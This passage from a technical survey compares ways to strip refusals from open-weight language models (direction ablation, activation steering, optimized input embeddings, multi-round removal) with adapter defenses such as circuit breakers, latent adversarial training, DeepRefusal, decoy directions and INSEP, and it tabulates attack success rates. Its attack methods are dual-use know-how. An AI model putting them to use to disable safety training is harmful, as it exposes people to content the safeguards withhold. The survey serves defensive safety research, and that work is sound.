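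Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests for professional advice and of questions too incomplete to answer. These directions were only partly aligned, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of them to the activations produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

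Removing refusal directions had more mixed results. On Gemma-2-9B, directions estimated from a single category overturned at most 14.1% of refusals. A direction that Joad and colleagues estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories overturned 81.1% on Gemma, 87.1% on Qwen-7B and 69.5% on Llama-3-8B. The paper also reports that removing the general safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, which seems inconsistent with the 1.8% it gives for that direction on Gemma. Refusal can evidently have several components and still depend heavily on one that they share. An attacker who chooses prompts badly may miss that shared component, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe.

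Young found similar results on recent models, though he tested complete releases rather than adapters. He measured how many of 972 harmful prompts the models still refused after several kinds of removal, each limited in how much it could disturb the model's responses to harmless prompts. The refined single-direction method first removes the direction's overlap with the average harmless activation. The last method fits a broader change to each edited matrix instead of estimating a direction.

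| Still refused (%) | Before removal | Difference of means | Refined single direction | Four directions | Broader edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 0.6 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 41.7 | 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

If several independent directions controlled refusal, removing four should generally work better than removing one. Removing four was clearly better only on Olmo-3.1, where the refined single-direction method left 65.0% of prompts refused, compared with 3.6% on the older OLMo-2. Testing a defense with only one method can be misleading. On Gemma-4, the plain difference-of-means method had no effect, while the broader edit removed almost every refusal.

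These figures are noisy. When Young repeated the searches on two smaller models, the refusal rate typically moved by about 9 percentage points, and once by 25. An attacker can also reach lower rates. Edited versions of Qwen3.8 and Olmo-3.1 that other people had published refused only 1.4% and 0.7% of the prompts, respectively.

### TAR and SEAM under abliteration

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two safeguards meant to stop attackers from training the refusals away. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to prefer refusals even afterwards. SEAM makes the training steps for harmful and harmless tasks oppose each other, so that learning to answer harmful requests damages the model's general abilities. Unlike Kuo and colleagues' own defense, abliteration-resistant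 tuning (ART), neither simulates the removal of a direction.

The safeguards appear to have been trained by full fine-tuning rather than as adapters, since the training procedure updates all of the model's parameters and the paper doesn't mention LoRA. The results therefore show what can happen to strong refusal training in general, and a LoRA might hold up better or worse.

The attack estimates a direction at each layer and edits one layer at a time, at three strengths. The weakest removes exactly the component along that direction. The other two subtract more than the whole component, which reverses it, so the test goes somewhat beyond removal. Kuo and colleagues tried all 96 possible edits to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and counted the attack as successful on a request if any of the edited models gave a harmful answer. They don't explicitly say that the directions came from each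 defended model, although the version of the attack in ART computes them on the model it is editing.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after this search.

| Test set | Base model | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |

SEAM appears perfectly safe on plain AdvBench requests, but after the attack it is almost as unsafe as the base model. The attack did not break the model. After a single edit chosen in advance, its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 63.0 to 61.5.

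Counting the best of 96 attempts could exaggerate the danger, because an attacker who doesn't know which edit will work would have to read up to 96 answers per request. Kuo and colleagues therefore also tested fewer edits per request, choosing them either at random or by their success on a separate set of prompts. These are the AdvBench results.

| Number of edits tried | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
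| SEAM, random edits | 4% | 16% | 28% | 49% | 96% |
| SEAM, edits chosen in advance | 84% | 95% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| TAR, random edits | 13% | 35% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| TAR, edits chosen in advance | 30% | 47% | 52% | 55% | 68% |

For SEAM, a single well-chosen edit accounts for most of the attack's success. Since the average edit succeeds on only 4% of requests, no more than about five of the 96 can be that effective, but an attacker needs to find only one. On HarmBench, however, the best edit chosen in advance succeeded on just 8% of requests, although five edits together reached 90%.

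TAR's resistance is harder to determine because the paper reports inconsistent figures. The main results give 62% for the full search on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, while the budget comparison gives 68% and 77% for what should be the same experiments. Another comparison, which uses a different judge and a separate portion of BeaverTails, gives 83%, compared with 26% in the main results. The AdvBench figures are close enough to support the conclusion that TAR helps but fails on most requests, but the HarmBench figures are too far apart to support any firm conclusion.

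Some of TAR's advantage may also come from damage to the model. The model with TAR scored 47.4 on MMLU, compared with 68.0 for the base model, and a weaker model may fail to give a harmful answer even when it doesn't refuse. TAR's resistance also doesn't extend to every model family. On BeaverTails, the attack succeeded on 16% of requests to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with TAR, but on 76% of requests to a Gemma model of about the same size with TAR.

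### Does the training objective matter?

How easily refusals can be removed may depend on whether a model learned them through supervised training or direct preference optimization (DPO). *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, although it examined whole models, the published training stages of OLMo 2 1B, rather than adapters. The model refused nearly all of 60 AdvBench prompts after supervised training, after DPO, and after later reinforcement learning. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals much less in the supervised version than in the later ones, even though the direction had hardly changed.

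This might mean that DPO makes refusal more dependent on one direction, but the stages also differed in data and training length, so Labunets doesn't attribute the difference to DPO. To answer the question for safety adapters, researchers would need to train two LoRAs on the same requests, one with each objective, and attack each with its own re-estimated direction. None of the works discussed here does that.

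Nguyen and colleagues held the prompts largely constant and compared supervised training, supervised training with written reasoning before each decision, and ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. In all three model families, the directions from supervised training and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. This shows that the objective affects where the refusal direction lies, but not that any of the three directions is harder to remove, since an attacker can estimate a new direction for each model.

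The wording of the refusals may matter as much as the objective. Labunets argues that if every training refusal begins with the same word, the updates push activations toward that word's direction and concentrate refusal there. He measures the concentration with the stable rank, which for a matrix M is

sr(M) = (sum of squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value).

The stable rank is 1 when all the rows of M lie along one line, and it rises as they spread over more directions. For the matrix that records the first token of each training refusal, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 16 if they are split equally among 16 first tokens. The model's activations for refused prompts, measured relative to the average for harmless prompts, were less varied, with stable ranks of only about 1 to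 3.

To test the idea, Labunets trained the OLMo model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings. He compared versions at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the activations spread over more directions, and removing a single direction reduced refusal less. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) raises the related concern that teaching only explicit styles of refusal may concentrate safety in a part of the activation space that is easy to edit.

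Varying the openings in an adapter's training data would be easy. However, Labunets attacked only one direction at a time, on a small model and with harmless questions. Young suggests that varied openings may be one reason Olmo-3.1 resists single-direction removal, but he didn't test this. The broader edit still removed most of that model's refusals.

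## Do adapters trained on hidden states resist steering and perturbation?

Refusal training specifies only what the model should write, so an adapter can satisfy it by strengthening a signal the base model already has. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training instead work on the model's hidden states, also called activations. Developers usually implement both with LoRAs, and both should in theory hold up better than refusal training when an attacker changes the activations directly.

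### Steering past zero

Activation steering adds a chosen vector v to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + av.

The number a sets the steering strength. Nguyen and colleagues use this form with v along the refusal direction, so steering pushes the model toward refusing when a is positive and toward complying when a is negative.

Ablation removes each activation's entire component along the refusal direction, whatever its size, while steering shifts every activation by the same amount. Suppose v = r, where r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is the unit direction from the earlier example, and the later layers again refuse when the component along r exceeds 3.

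| Amount along r | Before the attack | Ablation | Steering, a = −5 | Steering, a = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 7 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| Prompt B | 12 | 0 | 7 | 2 |

With steering at a = −5, the model answers prompt A but still refuses prompt B. At a = −10 it answers both, and the component of A's activation along the steering direction has become negative. If A's activation was (5, 5, 2), ablation changes it to (0.8, −0.6, 2), and steering at a = −10 changes it to (−1, −3, 2).

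Pushing the amount along r below zero matters if the adapter has put some of its safety outside r. The "sideways" adapter could survive ablation when the later layers added half of the third coordinate to the amount along r, because that half alone came to 3.4. Steering with a = −5 lowers the amount along r from 3.4 to −1.6. The third coordinate still contributes 3.4, but the total falls to −1.6 + 3.4 = 1.8, and the model answers.

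An attacker can't keep increasing the steering strength indefinitely, because a large push can disrupt the model's other computations. When Nguyen and colleagues steered fully fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B toward refusal at a strength of 10, the version with ordinary supervised training fell from 35.5% to 0% on a set of knowledge questions. The same kind of steering hardly changed Gemma-2-9B's scores. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tried 18 strengths on 200 harmful requests and found that some vectors suppressed refusal at first, but refusal leveled off or rose again as the strength increased. A test at a single strength can therefore miss a strength at which the attack works.

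The choice of layers and vectors also matters. *CircuitSteer* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B without a safety adapter on 100 AdvBench prompts, and the model refused 89% of them without steering. A method that steers several layers at once cut refusals to 0% at a strength of −3. With a common single-layer method, the model still refused 92% at that strength and 69% at −5. Equal strengths don't mean equal disturbance when one method steers more layers, but a defense tested only against the single-layer method would have looked much safer than it was.

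### Perturbing the input embeddings

A model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, called its embedding, by looking it up in a table. In an embedding attack, the attacker adds extra vectors to the prompt and uses gradients to adjust them until the model is likely to start complying. If Emb(x) is the sequence of embeddings for request x and e is the sequence of added vectors, the model receives

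h₀ = Emb(x) ⊕ e,

where ⊕ joins the two sequences end to end.

An optimized suffix works similarly, but each of its vectors must be an entry in the table because the attacker can only type text. The vectors in e can take any values, so with 20 added positions and vectors of length 4,096, the attacker can adjust 81,920 numbers.

Chat users can't do this because a chat window accepts only text. It is still a useful test because every text suffix is also a possible choice of e, so a model that withstood every embedding attack of a given length would also withstand every suffix of that length. But a successful embedding attack doesn't prove that a working suffix exists. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) argues that changing a model's internals can reveal failures that prompt tests miss, even for models that outsiders can only prompt. Its experiments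 covered only models derived from Llama-3-8B.

### Circuit breakers

Refusal training can leave a model fully able to write the harmful answer once an attacker gets past the refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to remove that ability with a method they call representation rerouting. They trained LoRA adapters on two sets of text, one containing harmful material and the other containing ordinary conversations and other examples of behavior worth keeping.

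Let h be the frozen base model's activation on a piece of text and h̃ the adapted model's activation on the same text. The two loss terms are

L_harm = max(0, cos(h, h̃)) on harmful text,

L_keep = ‖h − h̃‖ on text from the other set.

The first term reaches zero once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one or points away from it. If h is (3, 4), for example, then (4, −3) gives a loss of zero. The second term penalizes any change at all. At step t of T, the total loss is

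L = c(1 − t/2T) L_harm + c(t/2T) L_keep,

where c is a constant. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two weighted equally.

It is difficult to elicit harmful activations from a model that already refuses. Zou and colleagues found it practical to delete the harmful request and keep only the harmful answer, so that the adapter learns to act on the answer itself. The loss L_harm does not train the model to refuse, and a model with circuit breakers often produces incoherent text instead.

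This design should help against steering because even if an attacker suppresses the refusal, the model still has to produce the harmful activations to write the answer. Zou and colleagues tested this by finding the main direction in which harmful and harmless prompts differ at each of ten layers and adding it while the model ran. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

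| Attack | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Steering | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |

The Llama result under steering is striking, since the base model complied with nine requests in ten. But the paper gives results for only one steering strength per model, and the attack targeted refusal but was not tailored to the rerouting. A different strength or set of vectors might have worked better. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) reports that removing several refusal directions from the Mistral version works better than removing one.

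### The embedding attack that reached 100%

The embedding results for circuit breakers soon turned out to be too optimistic. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, attacked the same two models again with three changes:

- They replaced the optimizer, because the original attack depended heavily on its step size. Theirs uses only the sign of each gradient.
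- They started the search from the embeddings of a meaningful sentence. The original attack started from a string of repeated letters, and the models tended to go on repeating them after the compliant opening.
- They generated an answer after every fifth step of the search, 20 in all per request, and counted the request as a success if any answer was harmful.

| Attack success rate (%) | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
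|---|---|---|
| Original embedding attack | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100 | 100 |

The first two changes improved the search without using more resources. The third also gave the attacker more chances, so part of the final increase comes from counting successes more generously. That way of counting is appropriate for an attacker who can read 20 answers and keep the best.

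The same attack succeeded on every request against three models without circuit breakers: Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Schwinn and Geisler stress that the weakness isn't unique to circuit breakers, since nearly any model may fail if the attacker can set the input vectors freely and search for long enough. The 100% success rate therefore refutes the claim of high robustness to this attack, but it doesn't show whether circuit breakers help against weaker ones. Schwinn and Geisler recommend using the attack as a sanity check. If its success rate is very low, researchers should suspect a weak search.

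The attacker may not need to run a new search for each request. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that the same added vectors worked against the circuit-breaker model on 95% of a set of harmful requests. The paper suggests that these vectors disguise the activations, so the rerouting doesn't detect them as harmful.

### Harmful answers and broken ones

A model with circuit breakers may begin its answer by agreeing and then break down into nonsense, and a judge that relies on the opening will call the answer harmful. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, scored the same embedding attacks with two judges. They say the HarmBench judge tends to count such answers as successful attacks. The other judge, StrongREJECT, gives a finer score for how harmful the whole answer is,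 and they counted scores above 0.5 as successful attacks.

They compared circuit breakers and RepBend, the related method from the HARC comparison, with a new LoRA defense based on a triplet loss. Its term for harmful text is

max(0, d(h̃, p) − d(h̃, h) + m),

where d is a distance, p is the average of the adapted model's harmful activations, and m is a margin. The loss pulls harmful activations toward one another and away from their old positions, and a similar term keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from p. One version also trains against a small attack module inserted between layers, which learns to bring out harmful answers.

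The table shows results on Llama-3-8B for 41 requests. A request counts as a success if any of six attack settings worked.

| Defense | HarmBench judge (%) | StrongREJECT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 90.2 | 29.3 |
| RepBend | 73.2 | 39.0 |
| Triplet loss | 65.9 | 12.2 |
| Triplet loss with attack module | 75.6 | 4.9 |

Circuit breakers hardly help when the HarmBench judge scores the answers, but they prevent about two-thirds of the successful attacks when StrongREJECT does. The gap suggests that many answers started out compliant but were of little use to an attacker. The 100% figure also came from the HarmBench judge, but the gap doesn't necessarily undermine it. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 randomly chosen answers from each model and found only one that the judge had wrongly called harmful, and other answers to the same request did succeed.

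The choice of attack setting could reverse the ranking of RepBend and circuit breakers. With one setting, attacks succeeded on 20% of requests against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers, as scored by StrongREJECT. With another, the figures were 2% and 12%. With only 41 requests, the 4.9% for the best defense is two successes and the 12.2% is five, so the attack module's benefit is uncertain. The triplet defense was also much weaker on Mistral-7B, where the attacks succeeded on 34.1% of requests by StrongREJECT's scoring, compared with 41.5% for circuit breakers.

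Broken answers are also a problem when nobody is attacking. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, retrained circuit breakers with LoRA on four models and found that fluency fell close to zero on all but Llama-3.1-8B. They scored fluency on answers to harmful requests, where the adapter is meant to derail the text, so the results don't measure damage to ordinary conversations. But someone who asks a harmful question may get gibberish instead of a clear refusal.

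### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for disturbed activations by disturbing them during training. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used it to protect models against failures for which the developer has no examples. Split the model into a first part f, which turns the prompt xᵢ into activations, and a second part g, which turns those activations into an answer. With yᵢ as the desired answer, training solves

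min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ).

Here θ stands for the weights being trained, which are A and B for a LoRA. The inner step searches for the disturbance δᵢ, of length at most ε, that makes the desired answer least likely. The outer step then adjusts the weights to make that answer likely despite the disturbance.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the inner step more specific. Their disturbance makes a particular harmful answer ỹᵢ as likely as possible:

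min_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ).

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the activations at four layers spread through the model, and only at the prompt tokens. Combined with adversarial training on the embeddings, the method took about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training. Although the method trains the model against changes to its activations, they tested its resistance to jailbreaks only with text, using plain requests, prefilling and several prompt attacks.

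Training an adapter to resist disturbances up to a limit ε doesn't automatically make it resist larger steering pushes or removal of the direction. In the earlier example, the model refuses when the amount along r exceeds 3. Suppose a harmful prompt produces an amount of 5. With ε = 4, the worst disturbance leaves 1, and the model answers. Training could fix this by raising the amount to 8, so that the same disturbance leaves 4 and the model refuses. But steering with a = −6 would leave only 2, and ablation would leave 0, so the model would still answer in both cases.

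In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, the Llama-2-7B-chat adapter trained with perturbations at the fourth layer concentrated refusal in two dimensions. Most of the change came from the second dimension, which accounted for 20% of the variation, compared with about 5% in the original chat model and in an adapter trained with perturbed embeddings.

When each model was attacked by removing its own refusal direction, the model with latent adversarial training refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original chat model refused 20.4%, and the model with the adapter trained on embeddings refused 38.1%. The uncertainty ranges of the first two figures overlap, so latent adversarial training may not have made the model easier to attack, but it clearly did worse than training on embeddings. The direction taken from the model with latent adversarial training was also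 the most effective against all three models.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained circuit breakers as LoRA adapters with and without latent adversarial training. The two versions performed about equally overall, though the one with latent adversarial training tended to resist some prompt attacks better.

### Recent steering tests

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 steer a safety-tuned adapter toward compliance and measure the effect. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that tests how well defenses withstand model tampering, covers seven defenses and uses embedding attacks to test internal representations. Chua and colleagues designed HARC to resist only prompt attacks. Nguyen and colleagues steered a fully fine-tuned Gemma model away from refusal. Its refusals of harmless requests fell from 31.2% to 20.4%, while successful attacks rose only slightly. However, they were trying to correct over-refusal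 rather than find the most damaging vector.

Training on activations can stop strong prompt attackers. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a model to produce similar activations for a request with or without a jailbreak around it. Against attacker models trained from scratch to beat each defense, this training cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0% on Qwen3-8B and from 100% to 14% on Qwen3-1.7B. The attackers used only prompts, so these results don't show whether the defense would withstand steering.

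A model can pass static safety tests even if a small push to its activations would make it comply. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) compared three small models with altered versions that looked equally safe in those tests. An optimized push, limited to 6% of the activation's length, succeeded far more often against the altered versions. Random pushes of the same size worked at most 7% of the time, so the optimized attack exploited a specific weakness rather than just disrupting the model. A steering test of a safety adapter needs the same random-push control, a range of strengths, and a check that the answers still make sense.

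Steering can make a model less safe even when attackers have no access to its activations. *Steering Externalities* (2026) looked at operators who steer their own models for harmless reasons, such as reducing unnecessary refusals or getting answers in a fixed data format. The steering made the models easier to jailbreak for attackers who could only send prompts.

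## Can an adapter be trained to survive removal of the refusal direction?

Latent adversarial training exposes a model to damaging perturbations of its activations, but it gave little protection when an attacker removed the refusal direction. Several other methods defend against this attack specifically. ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART train the model to stay safe while the direction is missing. Extended refusal spreads refusal over a longer answer, and Decoy Direction Optimization plants a false direction for the attacker to find. INSEP shrinks the difference between harmful and harmless prompts that the attacker needs to estimate the direction.

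ReFAT, DeepRefusal and INSEP train LoRA adapters. Kuo and colleagues appear to have designed ART for full fine-tuning, though others have run it as a LoRA. The work on extended refusal describes fine-tuning but doesn't mention an adapter. Decoy Direction Optimization edits the weights directly.

### Training while the direction is missing

Ordinary refusal training can succeed just by strengthening the signal along the refusal direction. ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training), introduced by Yu and colleagues, blocks this shortcut by removing the direction from the activations during part of the training while still training the model to refuse. In the settings listed in *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), ReFAT uses a rank-128 LoRA, removes the direction about half of the time in the last three-quarters of the layers, and recomputes the direction every four steps.

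Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, built DeepRefusal on the same idea but removed the direction more irregularly. During training, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − Q·M·r(rᵀh),

where r is the unit refusal direction. Q is drawn once per layer and M once per token position in that layer, and each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.5, a given activation loses its component along r a quarter of the time. The LoRA, which has rank 16, must make a refusal likely despite these gaps. Some training examples also start with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal.

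The table shows attack success rates (ASRs), in percent, after ablating either the refusal direction from the base model or the one that Xie and colleagues computed on the defended model.

| Defense | Llama-3-8B, base model's direction | Llama-3-8B, own direction | Llama-2-7B, base model's direction | Llama-2-7B, own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Refusal training | 70.8 | 83.5 | 20.7 | 73.3 |
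| Circuit breakers | 48.0 | 1.2 | 7.9 | 66.0 |
| Latent adversarial training | 87.5 | 91.0 | – | – |
| DeepRefusal | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 36.9 |

On Llama-2, DeepRefusal appears to stop every attack that removes the base model's refusal direction, but some attacks succeed when the attacker recomputes the direction on the defended model. With circuit breakers on Llama-3, removing the base model's direction is a far more effective attack than removing the recomputed one. A tester should therefore try both directions. DeepRefusal also held up on Llama-3 against three other ways of constructing the direction, with attack success rates of 1.3% or less.

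The amount of ablation during training matters a great deal. On Llama-3, the attack still succeeded 73.5% of the time with p = 0.3, but only 3.3% of the time with p = 0.5 and never with p = 0.7. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 23.5% to 28.5% and then 40.5%. (The main results give 0.2% rather than 3.3% for what should be the same setting, so small differences between these figures mean little.)

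DeepRefusal computes the refusal direction once, before training. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, the attack succeeded 75.8% of the time. They found the recomputed directions unstable. Their variant differed from ReFAT in other ways, so this result doesn't settle whether ReFAT itself works.

ART (abliteration-resistant tuning) simulates the attack on the weights. At each step, it edits the layers of a copy of the model one at a time and keeps the edit that makes harmful answers most likely. It then works out which weight changes would make those answers less likely in the edited copy, and applies the changes to the unedited model. The loss for this part is

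−log(CE),

where CE is the cross-entropy of the harmful answer, which is high when the answer is unlikely. A second term preserves the model's behavior on safe text. So ART, unlike DeepRefusal, trains the attacked copy to avoid harmful answers and not specifically to refuse.

ART helps, but not nearly enough. On the BeaverTails prompts, it reduced the attack success rate from 93% to 49% for a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 99% to 65% for Llama-3.1-8B. Adding ART to the fine-tuning safeguard TAR on the Gemma model cut the rate from 76% to 55%. These figures are for the demanding attack described earlier, which tries many single-layer edits and counts as a success if any of them works. ART also made the Gemma model refuse 11% of a set of ordinary instructions, up from none.

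### Longer refusals

Most refusals are short and start similarly, which may be why they depend so heavily on one direction. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on longer refusals, which GPT-4o wrote for 4,289 harmful prompts. Each response included a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason for it. The training data also included 5,711 ordinary instructions.

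For each model, they recomputed the refusal direction and picked the one that reduced refusal most while keeping at least 70% of answers coherent. The table shows the percentage of harmful questions each model refused.

| Model | Base model, before → after ablation | Extended refusal, before → after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 |
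| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 |

Ablation also harmed the general abilities of the extended-refusal models more than those of the original models. The extended-refusal Llama-2 lost 4.6 points on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 0.7 for the original. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become more entangled with the rest of the model. If they are right, an attacker would have to damage the model to remove its refusals.

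The original models in this comparison had no extra training, so part of the benefit could come from training on thousands of additional refusals and not from their length. Training another version on short refusals to the same prompts would have separated the two effects. The overviews may also help for the reason Labunets gives, since responses that begin by describing different topics begin with different words. The attack removed only one direction at a time, and the method hasn't been tested against attacks that remove several.

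### A decoy for the attacker

Decoy Direction Optimization leaves the existing refusal mechanism in place and tries to mislead the attacker about where it is. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, rewrite a few neurons that normally have little effect on the model's output. Each of them reads a, the amount of the activation along the refusal direction r, and writes

s·βa²·σ(βa)·u

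into the residual stream. Here u is a direction perpendicular to r, s and β set the strength, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The output is close to zero when a is negative and grows roughly with the square of a when it is large.

Suppose s and β are both 1, and a is 7 for harmful prompts and 1 for harmless ones. The neuron writes about 49 units along u for the harmful prompts and 0.7 for the harmless ones. The two groups differ by 6 units along r but by 48 along u, so the difference of means has a cosine of only about 0.12 with the real refusal direction. An attacker who removes the difference of means should mostly remove the decoy. Optimizing u takes about two minutes on one GPU. This step is essential, because the attack still succeeded 72% of the time with random perpendicular directions.

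Muhamed and colleagues compared this edit with publicly released versions of several trained defenses on Llama-3-8B. They tested three attacks. The first removes the direction once, and the second uses Heretic, a free tool that automatically searches for the most effective weight edit. The third runs for up to eight rounds, each time estimating a new direction while all earlier removals are active, then removing that one too. The first three columns show attack success rates as percentages, and the last shows the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model answered when not under attack.

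| Defense | Removed once | Heretic, best of 200 edits | Worst of eight rounds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | – | 94.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 | 95.6 |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.8 | 82.3 | – | 20.8 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 60.4 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 98.4 |
| Decoy directions | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 | 91.6 |

(The eight-round figure for decoy directions is for a version with eight groups of decoys, which Muhamed and colleagues designed for attackers who remove several directions.)

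All the trained defenses in the table do well when the attacker removes one direction once. But ReFAT and latent adversarial training fail almost completely against Heretic. Every defense tested over eight rounds eventually lets through more than half of the harmful requests. RepBend holds up best overall, even though it wasn't designed around removing the refusal direction.

The decoy has another weakness. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have the original model. An attacker who had it could estimate the refusal direction there, where no decoy interferes, and then remove it from the edited version. Most safety adapters start from public base models, so this would often be possible.

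### How INSEP hides the difference

INSEP trains an adapter so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the direction the attacker estimates. For a prompt x, let p(x) be the amount of the activation along r at the last token. The separability ratio at one layer is

d = (mean of p for harmful prompts − mean of p for harmless prompts)² / (variance of p for harmful prompts + variance of p for harmless prompts).

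The table works this out for two harmful and two harmless prompts.

| Case | p, harmful | p, harmless | Gap between means | Sum of variances | Ratio d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6, 8 | 1, 3 | 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 25/2 = 12.5 |
| Everything ten times smaller | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.25/0.02 = 12.5 |
| Smaller gap | 4, 6 | 3, 5 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
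| Smaller gap, wider spread | 2, 8 | 1, 7 | 1 | 9 + 9 = 18 | 1/18 ≈ 0.06 |

To lower the ratio, the adapter has to bring the two averages closer together, spread out the prompts' activations, or both. Shrinking all the activations leaves the ratio unchanged.

Each of the 150 training steps works as follows:

1. Draw 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts at random and run the current model on them.
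2. Find the axis along which the harmful prompts lie farthest from the harmless average, relative to the spread. Pick the 64 prompts of each kind that this axis separates most clearly.
3. Compute r afresh from the chosen prompts, then compute d at every layer. By default, the loss uses only the layer where d is largest.
4. Update a rank-32 LoRA on the matrices that write the attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream.

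The second step acts as the adversary because it makes the adapter train on the prompts that are still easiest to tell apart. If the prompts of each kind are sorted along the axis, the best 64 are always consecutive. There are only 65 runs of 64 consecutive prompts in 128, so checking all 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs of runs finds the exact optimum without trying the roughly 10³⁷ possible sets of each kind.

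A model could easily make harmful and harmless prompts look alike by ceasing to refuse anything. The full loss therefore includes three terms that preserve behavior:

L = 4d/d₀ + 4R + 2C + 2P.

Here d₀ is the ratio before training. R is low when the model reproduces the base model's refusals, and C is low when it reproduces the base model's answers to harmless prompts. P is low when the model refuses even after an opening that agrees to help. Brugere and colleagues leave out cases where the base model answered a harmful prompt or refused a harmless one, so the adapter doesn't learn from those mistakes.

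On Llama-3.2-1B, training moved both parts of the ratio in the intended direction. At one middle layer, the gap between the averages fell from 2.13 to 0.09 and the standard deviation rose from 0.39 to 1.33. Before training, a random harmful prompt scored higher along r than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, it did so 48.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

Another direction, which also takes the spread of the model's activations into account, still separates the prompts 99.9% of the time. An attack that removed this direction instead raised the harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0.395 for the base model but only to 0.036 for the INSEP model. The direction seems to track what a prompt is about more than whether the model will refuse it.

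Brugere and colleagues also tested the loss on Qwen2.5-7B by removing one term at a time. Without the separability term, the harm score after plain ablation rose from 0.052 to 0.381. Without the term for harmless answers, the score fell to 0.030, but only 59% of the answers were coherent.

### Seven defenses, five attacks and eight models

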